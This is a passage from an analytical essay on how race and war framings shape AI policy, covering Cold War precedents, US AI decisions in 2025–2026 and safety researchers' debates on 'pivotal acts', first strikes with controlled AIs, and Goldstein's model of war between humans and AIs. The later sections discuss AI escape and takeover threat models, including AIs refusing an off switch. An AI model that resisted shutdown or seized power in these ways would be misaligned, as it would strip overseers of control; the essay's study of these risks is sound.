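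The space race also made cooperation harder. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. Congress responded by forbidding NASA to spend money on a joint landing without its consent.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and left a lot of flammable material inside. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew couldn't open it against the pressure. NASA hadn't classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket wasn't fuelled. Haste probably contributed, since engineers were trying to keep to the schedule while still making many changes to the spacecraft. But NASA had used pure oxygen on every earlier crewed flight without a fire, so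 overconfidence is also a good explanation.

Three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in Soyuz 1, a new spacecraft that had had serious problems in every uncrewed test. After the fire, NASA sent nobody into space for more than 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, and still reached the Moon on time. So a leader can pause for safety and win, at least when its rival is having accidents too. But the fire was an unmistakable warning that left the rest of the programme intact, and AI developers may not get one like it.

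### What rivalry didn't prevent

Defenders of the race frame can point out that the superpowers made agreements while each still saw the other as a deadly enemy. In 1963 they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a freeze on missile launchers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

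The ABM Treaty took years of persuasion. At a summit in June 1967, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. That September McNamara argued in public that if the US built a heavy defence, the Soviets would build enough missiles to "cancel out our defensive advantage" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In the same speech he announced a lighter defence. Five years later both countries accepted his argument by signing the treaty.

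Critics can reply that gentler language came before the agreements of 1963. On 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans in a speech to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. The two governments signed the hotline agreement ten days later and the test ban in August. But the Cuban Missile Crisis probably led to both the speech and the agreements. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. Arms agreements also had limits. SALT, which came later, restricted launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile.

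The fear of losing a war has also sped up work that nearly everyone is glad of. In 1941 Oxford scientists took penicillin to the US, where the government got drug companies to share what they learned about making it. American output rose about eightyfold between 1943 and 1944, and the Allies had more than two million doses ready for D-Day. But making penicillin faster didn't make a catastrophe more likely, and the companies cooperated instead of cutting corners to beat each other. The closest equivalent in AI would be a wartime effort on alignment, with companies sharing their results, rather than a race to build more capable systems.

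### Remembering the mistakes

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) draws a lesson from the German bomb and the missile gap. In both cases, brilliant and well-meaning experts thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy, helped their country to sprint, and later regretted it. The article still accepts that the scientists were "surely right" to act in 1942 on what they knew, and it recommends better intelligence and more scepticism rather than complacency. It takes the figure of four Soviet missiles from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, but wrongly attributes it to a 1961 intelligence estimate. The estimate of September 1961 gave 10 to 25 launchers.

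A larger problem is that mistaken races make better stories. Belfield, who sets out the same argument at greater length, concedes in the comments that the essay can't show how common such mistakes are. Other cases point in different directions:

| | Rival was racing | Rival wasn't racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders thought it was** | British and German warships before 1914 | The German bomb from mid-1942; the Soviet bombers of the 1950s |
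| **Leaders thought it wasn't, or that it was far behind** | The Soviet atomic bomb; Soviet biological weapons | Hard to find, because nothing happened |

The missile gap is hard to place in the table because the Soviets were working hard on a better missile. American officials were right about the rivalry but wrong about the number of missiles and the timing.

Americans also underestimated the Soviets. Houghton, a historian of nuclear intelligence, notes that American experts expected a Soviet atomic bomb no earlier than 1953, almost four years after it came. So governments don't always exaggerate a rival's progress, although armed forces and their suppliers have an obvious reason to do so.

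Biological weapons show that the consequences of misjudging a race matter as well as the direction of the error. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons but assumed that the US would cheat, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history with no rival to race against. The US failed to notice that the Soviets were racing, yet it suffered no attack, probably in part because it still had nuclear weapons to deter one. Holding back while a rival races isn't always a disaster, though it could have been if Hitler had built an atomic bomb.

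A few selected cases can't be used to estimate how likely it is that today's talk of a race is mistaken. They are better evidence that a mistaken belief can change policy and help to bring about a real race, and that correcting the belief may not undo the policy. The decision to start the Manhattan Project is easy to defend, but it is harder to defend how little changed after November 1944, when captured documents indicated that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

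### How AI differs

Satellites eventually settled the argument about Soviet missiles, but they can't photograph what software can do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't exist. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had much the same effect, even though missiles can be counted. However, anyone can test the AI models that Chinese companies release, while American analysts couldn't test Soviet missiles. The uncertainty is mostly about what companies and governments keep secret.

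The money for AI also comes mainly from companies rather than governments. Belfield worried in 2022 that fear of China might lead the US government to launch a sprint costing 0.4% of GDP, or about $84 billion a year. American companies now spend several times that on data centres without a government order. In 2024, a commission advising Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. A national effort like that would speed up a race that companies are already running, and learning that China wasn't racing wouldn't end that race.

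Belfield also argues that scientists have a lot of power over whether a sprint happens, because a sprint needs experts to call for it and then work on it. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project alone, and his departure hardly delayed the bomb. AI researchers could still slow a project if many of them left together, but they will lose some of that power as AI does more of the research.

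## Government decisions that gave the race as their reason

Historians of the missile gap can read what officials told each other in secret, but the files on recent AI decisions are still closed, so the evidence consists of public statements, leaked drafts and remarks by unnamed insiders. A politician who cites the race with China may be giving the real reason for a decision or an excuse. The stated reason is more convincing when the politician would otherwise have preferred a different decision.

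### The order that Trump called off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that the company refused to release it to the public. The White House responded by drafting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences, but it also created a voluntary review in which companies could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before giving them to other "trusted partners". Those partners would use the models to protect critical infrastructure.

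On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

After the White House postponed the signing of an AI executive order, President Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". China wasn't the only reason he gave. The fuller version of his remarks in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* shows that he also talked about jobs and thought the order "could have been a blocker".

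Twelve days later, Trump signed an order after all. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is very close to the draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

| Part of the order | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Light regulation as a source of America's lead; "global AI dominance" as an aim | Same |
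| Government networks | Deadlines of 30 to 60 days for better defences and more hiring; a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws | Same |
| Models under review | The National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability | Same |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Role of the national standards institute | Its director advises on the review | The commerce secretary advises, through the director |
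| Compulsory licensing | Nothing in the review section authorises it | Same, word for word |
| Crime | Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to hack | Same |

The remaining differences are matters of style, such as "United States" for "U.S.". Neither version mentions China.

### The race argument and its rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, phoned the president shortly before the ceremony. He warned that the review would slow innovation and hurt the US in its race with China, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). He also feared that officials might one day make the review compulsory. Sacks used the race argument to lobby, so lobbying and the race argument are not separate explanations. Whether the race argument changed the outcome depends on whether Trump would have signed if Sacks had complained only about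 regulation.

The race was probably not the main reason for the delay of Trump's AI executive order. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The same source called the order "just something doomers wanted", so this person seems to have supported the delay and had no obvious motive for leaving out a better-sounding reason.

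Reporters heard several other explanations for Trump's decision. Some chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. A source in the tech industry questioned why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws, and whether a 90-day window would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. *The Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump, but Musk and Meta said the two men had spoken to him only after he had decided. Semafor thought the lobbying worked because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office already favoured faster development. The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary review, according to Fortune (2026).

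The final text helps to separate these explanations. The draft already contained the clause about licensing, so the delay gained nothing for people who feared that the review would turn into licensing. It did gain 60 days for people who worried about speed. Companies had reportedly asked for a window of only 14 days. A shorter window fits the race argument, but it also fits any company's wish to sell its product sooner.

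Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a 90-day window is a real drawback in a fast-moving race. They note that companies once released six models in three months, and wonder whether the government has enough staff to review so many. But the window would have delayed the release of a finished model, not work on the next one, and companies can use unreleased models in their own research. Rivals also learn from releases, as DeepSeek did from o1, so a later release might slow them down too.

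Delaying releases does more harm if winning means getting the world to use American technology, which is how Sacks defines it. But his arguments aren't very consistent. He had said on his podcast that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. If so, a voluntary review would hardly have slowed them down.

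### From a voluntary review to withheld models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version that Anthropic had released to the public. Trump's explanation in May, taken at face value, had suggested that the government would leave the leading American companies alone. The Brennan Center (2026) called the controls a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. They also took the model away from Americans, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

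Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration had cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July, so the delay was much shorter than 30 days.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". People on the right have drawn the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation complains in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get a licence. The government finished a framework for the voluntary review in August but kept it secret, and still hadn't published it in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

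Sacks was therefore right that a voluntary system could become compulsory, although the government used export controls rather than the review he opposed. The race argument had helped to stop a mild measure in May but didn't prevent a much harsher one in June. The most likely explanation is that officials took the danger seriously once it took a form they could easily picture, a model that can break into banks. A grudge may also have contributed, because the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models.

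But officials could also have defended the export controls as part of the race, because the controls kept a powerful American model out of foreign hands. The race framing could support both leaving AI companies alone and taking a leading company's model off the market three weeks later, so it doesn't explain either decision very well.

By September, the companies and the president had swapped positions. On 12 September Dario Amodei said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces". He also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. *Why Trump will not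 yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

The heads of three leading AI companies were asking for limits on AI development, and Trump used the race argument against them. This is the best evidence that his use of the argument isn't just a product of lobbying by AI companies. It doesn't show whether he would accept more regulation if China were far behind.

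### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Action Plan of July 2025 is full of race language, but Trump had started to remove AI rules before it existed. On his first day back in office, in January, he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. A few days later he told officials to change any policies that might hold AI back. The plan then called for less red tape and, as Arbel and Tokson point out, for deleting references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal AI safety frameworks.

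Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, saying it held back innovation. He kept the promise on the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said the model showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order, according to Transformer, but R1 can't have caused a promise made months before its release. It is also hard to see how deleting references to diversity would help beat China, and Republicans had already opposed diversity programmes for years.

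Alongside deregulation, the plan recommended research into how AI models work and government testing of the most capable ones for national security risks. These recommendations evidently reflect the view that a country can race and still do some safety work, as Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued.

### Hegseth's directive

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into various military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as writing that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Few official statements come closer to describing AI development as a total war, since Hegseth acknowledges the danger of imperfect alignment and accepts it in advance.

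How reckless this is depends on the system. If a program that schedules lorry repairs is slightly misaligned, some lorries will arrive late, so it is reasonable to put speed first. A misaligned autonomous weapon could kill the wrong people, and a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. But Hegseth stated the comparison as a general rule, and a rule that is sensible for today's office software could still be in force when the software is far more dangerous.

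Hegseth's subordinates have to follow an order, unlike a speech, so an officer who wants another three months of tests must now argue against a written instruction from the defence secretary. Describing AI development as a race can therefore affect many small decisions, even if it didn't change Hegseth's own mind. He might have wanted faster purchasing with or without China.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits the directive less well. The company wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on use for "any lawful purpose" and then designated the company a supply chain risk. If the Pentagon had feared moving too slowly above all else, it would have had a reason to settle with one of the best AI companies in the country, so it seems to have cared at least as much about who sets the terms.

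### State laws and the attempt to block them

Opponents of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on AI safety testing, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom didn't cite China when he vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of using them. He also mentioned how many of the world's leading AI companies were in California, so he may have worried more about losing them to other states than about China.

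Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. By then the race argument had become more prominent, because DeepSeek had released R1 and the White House had published its AI Action Plan. The main difference between the bills was that SB 53 required much less of companies. Race talk may have contributed to that, since a legislator who wanted a law to pass had reason to write one that was hard to attack as helping China.

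Congress gave the race argument a clearer test. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", and the head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Senators had heard objections from state governments, child safety groups and musicians, among others.

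Many of those senators believed that America was in an AI race with China. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would fall behind "everywhere", but he voted to remove the moratorium. A senator can therefore believe that America must beat China without supporting deregulation, for example because they think Tennessee should be able to protect its singers.

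Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, this time citing national and economic security. New York's governor still signed an AI safety law later that month. Semafor reported that by May 2026 the White House had privately told OpenAI it could keep seeking regulation in the states.

### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

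In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-like programme to reach AGI its leading recommendation. The commission had an official platform, members from both parties and a famous precedent to cite, but Congress didn't create the programme. This suggests that describing AI development as a race isn't enough to make a government launch such an effort. Companies were already spending enormous sums on the same goal, so a legislator could fully believe in the race and still see no need for public funding.

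### Deregulation as a general pattern

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that decisions like Trump's belong to a worldwide pattern, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. He thinks the belief rests on three assumptions, all of them false:

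- **A faster country gains a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Regulation slows innovation down a lot.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help companies. Much of the research he draws on is about environmental rules.
- **Speed without safeguards makes a country safer.** He expects it to help hackers and propagandists first, then people who want to make biological weapons, and eventually to leave everyone with AGI that nobody can control.

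The third reply is the most persuasive. The first is weaker than it seems, because a country that is only slightly ahead may feel that it can't risk any delay. On the second, one of the reviews Abiri cites finds that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is good evidence that regulation costs companies little, but weaker evidence that it speeds them up. Reviewing an AI model before release also differs from limiting a factory's smoke, because the review can take up much of the time before a better model replaces the one being reviewed.

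Abiri tests whether deregulation delivers the security its supporters promise, not whether describing AI development as a race causes deregulation. He thinks the belief that deregulation brings security persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. If he is right, the race is partly an excuse for deregulation, and without it people might just find another excuse.

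The pattern has large exceptions. Besides the Senate vote and the state laws, the European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024 with binding rules for the most powerful models, even though European leaders also say they want to lead in AI. In the US, the Commerce Department announced agreements in early 2026 to test leading companies' models before release, so testing expanded under an administration that often talks about winning. Opponents of the May order argued that these tests made it unnecessary.

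### Chip controls

Describing AI development as a race has also led to regulation. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that America wasn't prepared to compete with China over AI. It recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment. The publication Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief among officials that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Reporters who spoke privately to Biden's senior officials during his last weeks in office found that every conversation about AI came back to China.

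These controls are better evidence that beliefs about a race can change decisions than anything Trump did to deregulate AI. They cost American companies sales and Nvidia fought them, so a government that only wanted to please the industry would have had no reason to impose them. But officials might still have restricted the chips for ordinary military reasons, so the belief in a race to AGI may have broadened the controls rather than caused them.

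Trump at first relaxed some of the controls, but in November 2026 his Commerce Department tightened them again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chips.

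### Talks with China

The US and Chinese governments talked more about AI in 2026 even as they competed, although critics of race language expect it to make cooperation harder. Bessent, who led much of this work for the US, wrote in the spring that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Around the same time, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two countries were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

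When Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September, they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, close to what Xiao Qian had asked for in Shanghai. In November Bessent announced a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI in general. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

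Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement. He insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

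*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither the US nor China has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work. A human could be "involved" by pressing a button every time a machine recommends it. The agreement also doesn't limit what either country can build. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Race thinking may therefore have kept limits on development off the agenda, though it didn't prevent talks.

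### What difference the race frame made

The race framing mostly gave Trump a reason for deregulation he already wanted. Before R1 appeared, he had promised to repeal Biden's order. He disliked the May order because he saw it as regulation, and he kept his position when the companies changed theirs. Without China, he would probably have justified deregulation by talking about jobs and red tape, as he often does.

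Having a good reason available can still affect the result. Sacks needed an argument that would work in one phone call, and "China will catch up" is quicker to explain than the administrative burden of model testing. The same argument failed in the Senate, where its opponents had weeks to respond and were accountable to voters. It may be most persuasive when a few people decide quickly, as they probably would about advanced AI in a crisis.

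The race framing also seems to have influenced which safety measures survived. An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods delay a country's AI development by almost no time, so the race argument gave nobody much reason to oppose them. Trump rejected a slowdown, which would have delayed development. The controls on Fable are the main exception, and they followed a specific fear about hacking. People who want stricter rules may therefore do better by demonstrating a particular danger than by arguing about the word "race".

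Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the secret framework and a law that would let the government temporarily restrict dangerous models, subject to the courts. Democrats also talk about beating China, so the race framing will survive the change of majority, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. If he cited the race with China to veto a bill that wouldn't slow companies down, such as one that only made them publish their safety plans, it would be hard to believe that the race was his main reason.

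## War and race language among AI developers and safety researchers

Governments mostly fear that a rival country will build powerful AI first. Some AI safety researchers fear that anyone will build it carelessly, because one careless project could kill everybody. A few have concluded that the first group with an AI it can control should use it to stop all the others. These researchers had no particular wish to beat China, so concern about safety alone can lead people to something like a war plan.

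### The pivotal act

Researchers call such a step a pivotal act. A contributor to the online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* edited a reference page to limit the term to good actions that transform the situation. This makes the term hard to apply, because critics dispute whether it would be good for one group to stop all the others. Some researchers also use it for anything that ends the danger, including a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, but the argument is mostly about acts that use force.

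Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expected five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, because the chips that train AI (GPUs) are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He argued that if the most powerful groups agreed to hold back, they would only gain time, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. He also argued that a careful company couldn't solve the problem by building a weak, harmless AI, because that wouldn't stop a careless company from building something stronger a few months later.

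He concluded that the first group would have to do something drastic, and that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not do it. His usual example was "burn all GPUs". He said he didn't advocate this, and offered it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He thought the real options were too far outside respectable opinion to discuss.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he would accept an AI that could do such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is easier to understand because he thought everyone would almost certainly die otherwise. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, a gamble near that limit would, on average, kill at least 500 million people and save at most 400 million, counting only people alive today. His reasoning resembles the total war frame, with extinction in place of defeat, and it depends just as heavily on how certain the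 disaster is.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that planning a pivotal act does harm years before the act itself. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagined a company that intended to hack its competitors, destroy their hardware or threaten them until they stopped. Employees who left would spread news of the plan. Competitors would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would hurry to get powerful AI first. Inside the company, new employees with doubts would look like potential traitors. If the team built its AI, it would feel pressure to use the system before anyone could interfere.

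In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that the company's chief executive should be nervous too, because employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day steal a copy of the AI to serve their own idea of it.

Critch's complaint was partly about language. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AI companies should shut down their competitors by force. Others said some company should "melt all the chip fabs", then explained that they were exaggerating. Critch wanted less of this joking because it could badly frighten people who didn't realise it was a joke. But his argument is a prediction, and he had no case to test it on because he thought no leading AI company had adopted a plan to shut down competitors by force.

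Critch also thought the plan's supporters had overlooked an alternative. Before a company could build AI strong enough for a pivotal act, it would probably develop AI with other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI. He even wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying the hardware of a runaway AI, such as electromagnetic pulses that ruin electronics without a large explosion. He objected only to AI companies planning it. Hendrycks and colleagues give this job to states in their proposal for deterring dangerous projects by sabotage.

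The replies to Critch's essay on the Alignment Forum were mostly about whether governments would ever act. The researcher John Wentworth pointed out that governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, although they had seen frightening demonstrations and had plenty of ideas for regulating it. He also complained that Critch had listed the downsides of acting alone without comparing its chances of success with those of a joint effort. Wentworth thought acting alone was more likely to work by "multiple orders of magnitude". Another commenter doubted that plans for pivotal acts made much difference to the race, because companies already had more than enough reasons to join it.

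Wentworth was right that a plan with serious costs can still be the best one available. But "multiple orders of magnitude" seems far too confident. As another commenter noted, a group that destroyed the world's GPUs would make an enemy of every government, and they would rebuild the chip factories. To stop them, the group would need an AI that could defeat their armed forces, and it would probably have to govern the world afterwards. An AI that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as one that people could trust with anything.

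About a year later, Wentworth conceded that he deserved to lose some credit for his prediction, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development. Events in 2026 gave Critch more support. The Trump administration seems to have adopted export controls because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. But those controls restricted who could use a model. They didn't stop anyone from building a more dangerous one, and Yudkowsky and Critch both think somebody has to prevent that.

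Critch's later essay proposed a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies would each build part of a defence against rogue AI. They might make the internet more secure and install devices that disable any computer running such an AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would control the devices and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans were, and that vague plans only sound gentler.

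He had a point, since a peaceful description can hide a lot of force. But dividing the work also changes the plan itself, because each participant can refuse to do its part. A company that acts alone has to persuade only its own staff, whom it may have hired because they already agreed.

### War between people who control their AIs

Yudkowsky mainly fears AI that escapes control. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the researcher Seth Herd asks what would happen if AI stayed under human control. He expects the first powerful AIs to follow orders, partly because obedience seems easier to build than good values, and partly because people who run AI projects like power. If nobody stopped AI from spreading, more and more people would control a system that could improve itself. Any of them could order their AI to hide, build weapons in secret and attack. Herd thinks the most ruthless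 person would be the most likely to attack first, and that whoever did so would probably win.

The danger would grow with the number of people who had such an AI. Suppose each has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 5% a year with five people and 63% with 100. Herd thinks the world might survive for a while if only a handful of people had one. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which has worked so far, but with only nine countries.

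One commenter said the argument contradicted itself. A first strike that could defeat everyone else would be a pivotal act, so if such a strike is possible, a pivotal act is too. Herd agreed that the same abilities would allow both, but feared that good people would hesitate too long and leave the strike to someone worse.

A first strike is also far from certain to win. Nuclear submarines can retaliate after a surprise attack, and an AI with many hidden copies might be able to as well. Deterrence should work better if people are in charge of the AIs, because people have families and cities to lose.

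Herd hoped that spreading his worry would make people work harder to prevent this outcome. But within two days of publishing the essay, he concluded that the first groups with such an AI would probably attempt a pivotal act before others caught up, even if it was risky. He hoped they would use their AIs to enforce a worldwide moratorium with as little force as possible and share the benefits. The same warning can therefore encourage people to seek an agreement or to strike first, depending on whether they expect others to hold back.

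### AI as the enemy

If AI escapes control, people may come to see the AI itself as the enemy. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether the two sides could make peace. He starts from James Fearon's model, in which war destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so both could do better by making a deal. Suppose humans and AIs each have a 50% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20% of the resources. Fighting is then worth 40% of the total to each side, and both should prefer any division that gives each of them at least that much.

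Goldstein thinks humans and AIs could easily fail to find such a deal, because they may disagree about who would win. If humans think they have an 80% chance and AIs put their own chance at 60%, humans will demand at least 64% of the resources and AIs at least 48%, for a total of 112%. Such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought before.

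A deal between humans and AIs may also fail because AIs are getting stronger. Humans would expect the AIs to demand better terms later, which gives humans a reason to attack while they can still win. An off switch is especially hard to bargain over, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker and may then be unable to enforce the rest of the deal.

Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be harder to limit than a war between humans. Human enemies often stop at obvious lines, such as a coast, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work partly because both sides have similar things to lose, so each spares the other's cities in the hope of saving its own. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Biological weapons, which humans have good reason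 to ban, might not harm AIs at all.

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a trust dilemma. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If one side wages total war against a restrained enemy, it gets 0.3 and the enemy gets 0. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Humans have fairly often reached that level of confidence about each other, but have no experience of doing so with AIs.

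Calling AIs the enemy could make a deal with them less likely. Goldstein warns that leaders may blame AIs for unemployment, and draws on research suggesting that ethnic conflicts turn violent when a group fears for its existence. A politician who wanted to negotiate with a hated enemy would also risk looking like a traitor.

But calling AIs mere tools could also prevent a deal. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, so those people may not see AIs as parties to bargain with. The difficulties over measurement, growth and off switches would remain however people describe AIs.

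Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast AIs improve, and property rights that would let AIs gain from peaceful trade. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war would have a border. The danger is that a hostile AI would use its property or territory to prepare for a war it could win. Goldstein's model also covers only AIs about as powerful as humans, since a far stronger AI would have no need to bargain with us. A deal therefore makes most sense together with firm limits on AI growth, and even then humans would need a way to check that the AIs were keeping to the deal.

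Describing AI as the enemy may also help by bringing humans together, as RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise suggested. That might make peace between countries easier while making it harder to reach peace with AIs.

### Competition or caution

Many people who work on AI safety have to decide whether to help build the technology they fear. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described two ways of thinking about this in his 2021 essay *Making the Best of the Most Important Century*. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who leads the development of transformative AI, because they may shape everyone's future. In the "caution" frame, what matters most is avoiding hasty and careless development, whoever leads.

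These frames often lead people to favour opposite actions. People who think in terms of competition tend to want faster development and a tougher foreign policy, while those who think in terms of caution tend to want slower development and more cooperation between countries. Karnofsky saw merit in both but worried that people would give competition too much weight. He also noted that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it could safely slow down afterwards, as Aschenbrenner later argued.

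From the point of view of competition, a careful AI company should stay at the frontier, among the developers of the most capable models, because otherwise less careful companies will make the important decisions. The answer is less obvious from the point of view of caution. By staying, the company can study dangerous models and show others how to handle them, but it also pressures its rivals to go faster.

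Whether a careful company should stay in the race depends partly on how much its presence makes other companies hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company will build superintelligence first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if it is the careful company and 20% if it is any other. If the careful company leaves, the risk is 20%. If it stays and has a 25% chance of coming first, the overall risk is about 16%. But if its presence makes the other companies hurry, and this raises their risk from 20% to 25%, the overall risk is 20% whether it stays or leaves. If the effect on the other companies is any larger, it would be better to leave.

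Both frames allow this calculation, but someone worried about competition will focus on the company's chance of coming first, while someone worried about haste will focus on its effect on rivals. The effect on rivals is much harder to measure, so a company can easily overlook it, especially if it would prefer to stay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that general requirement.

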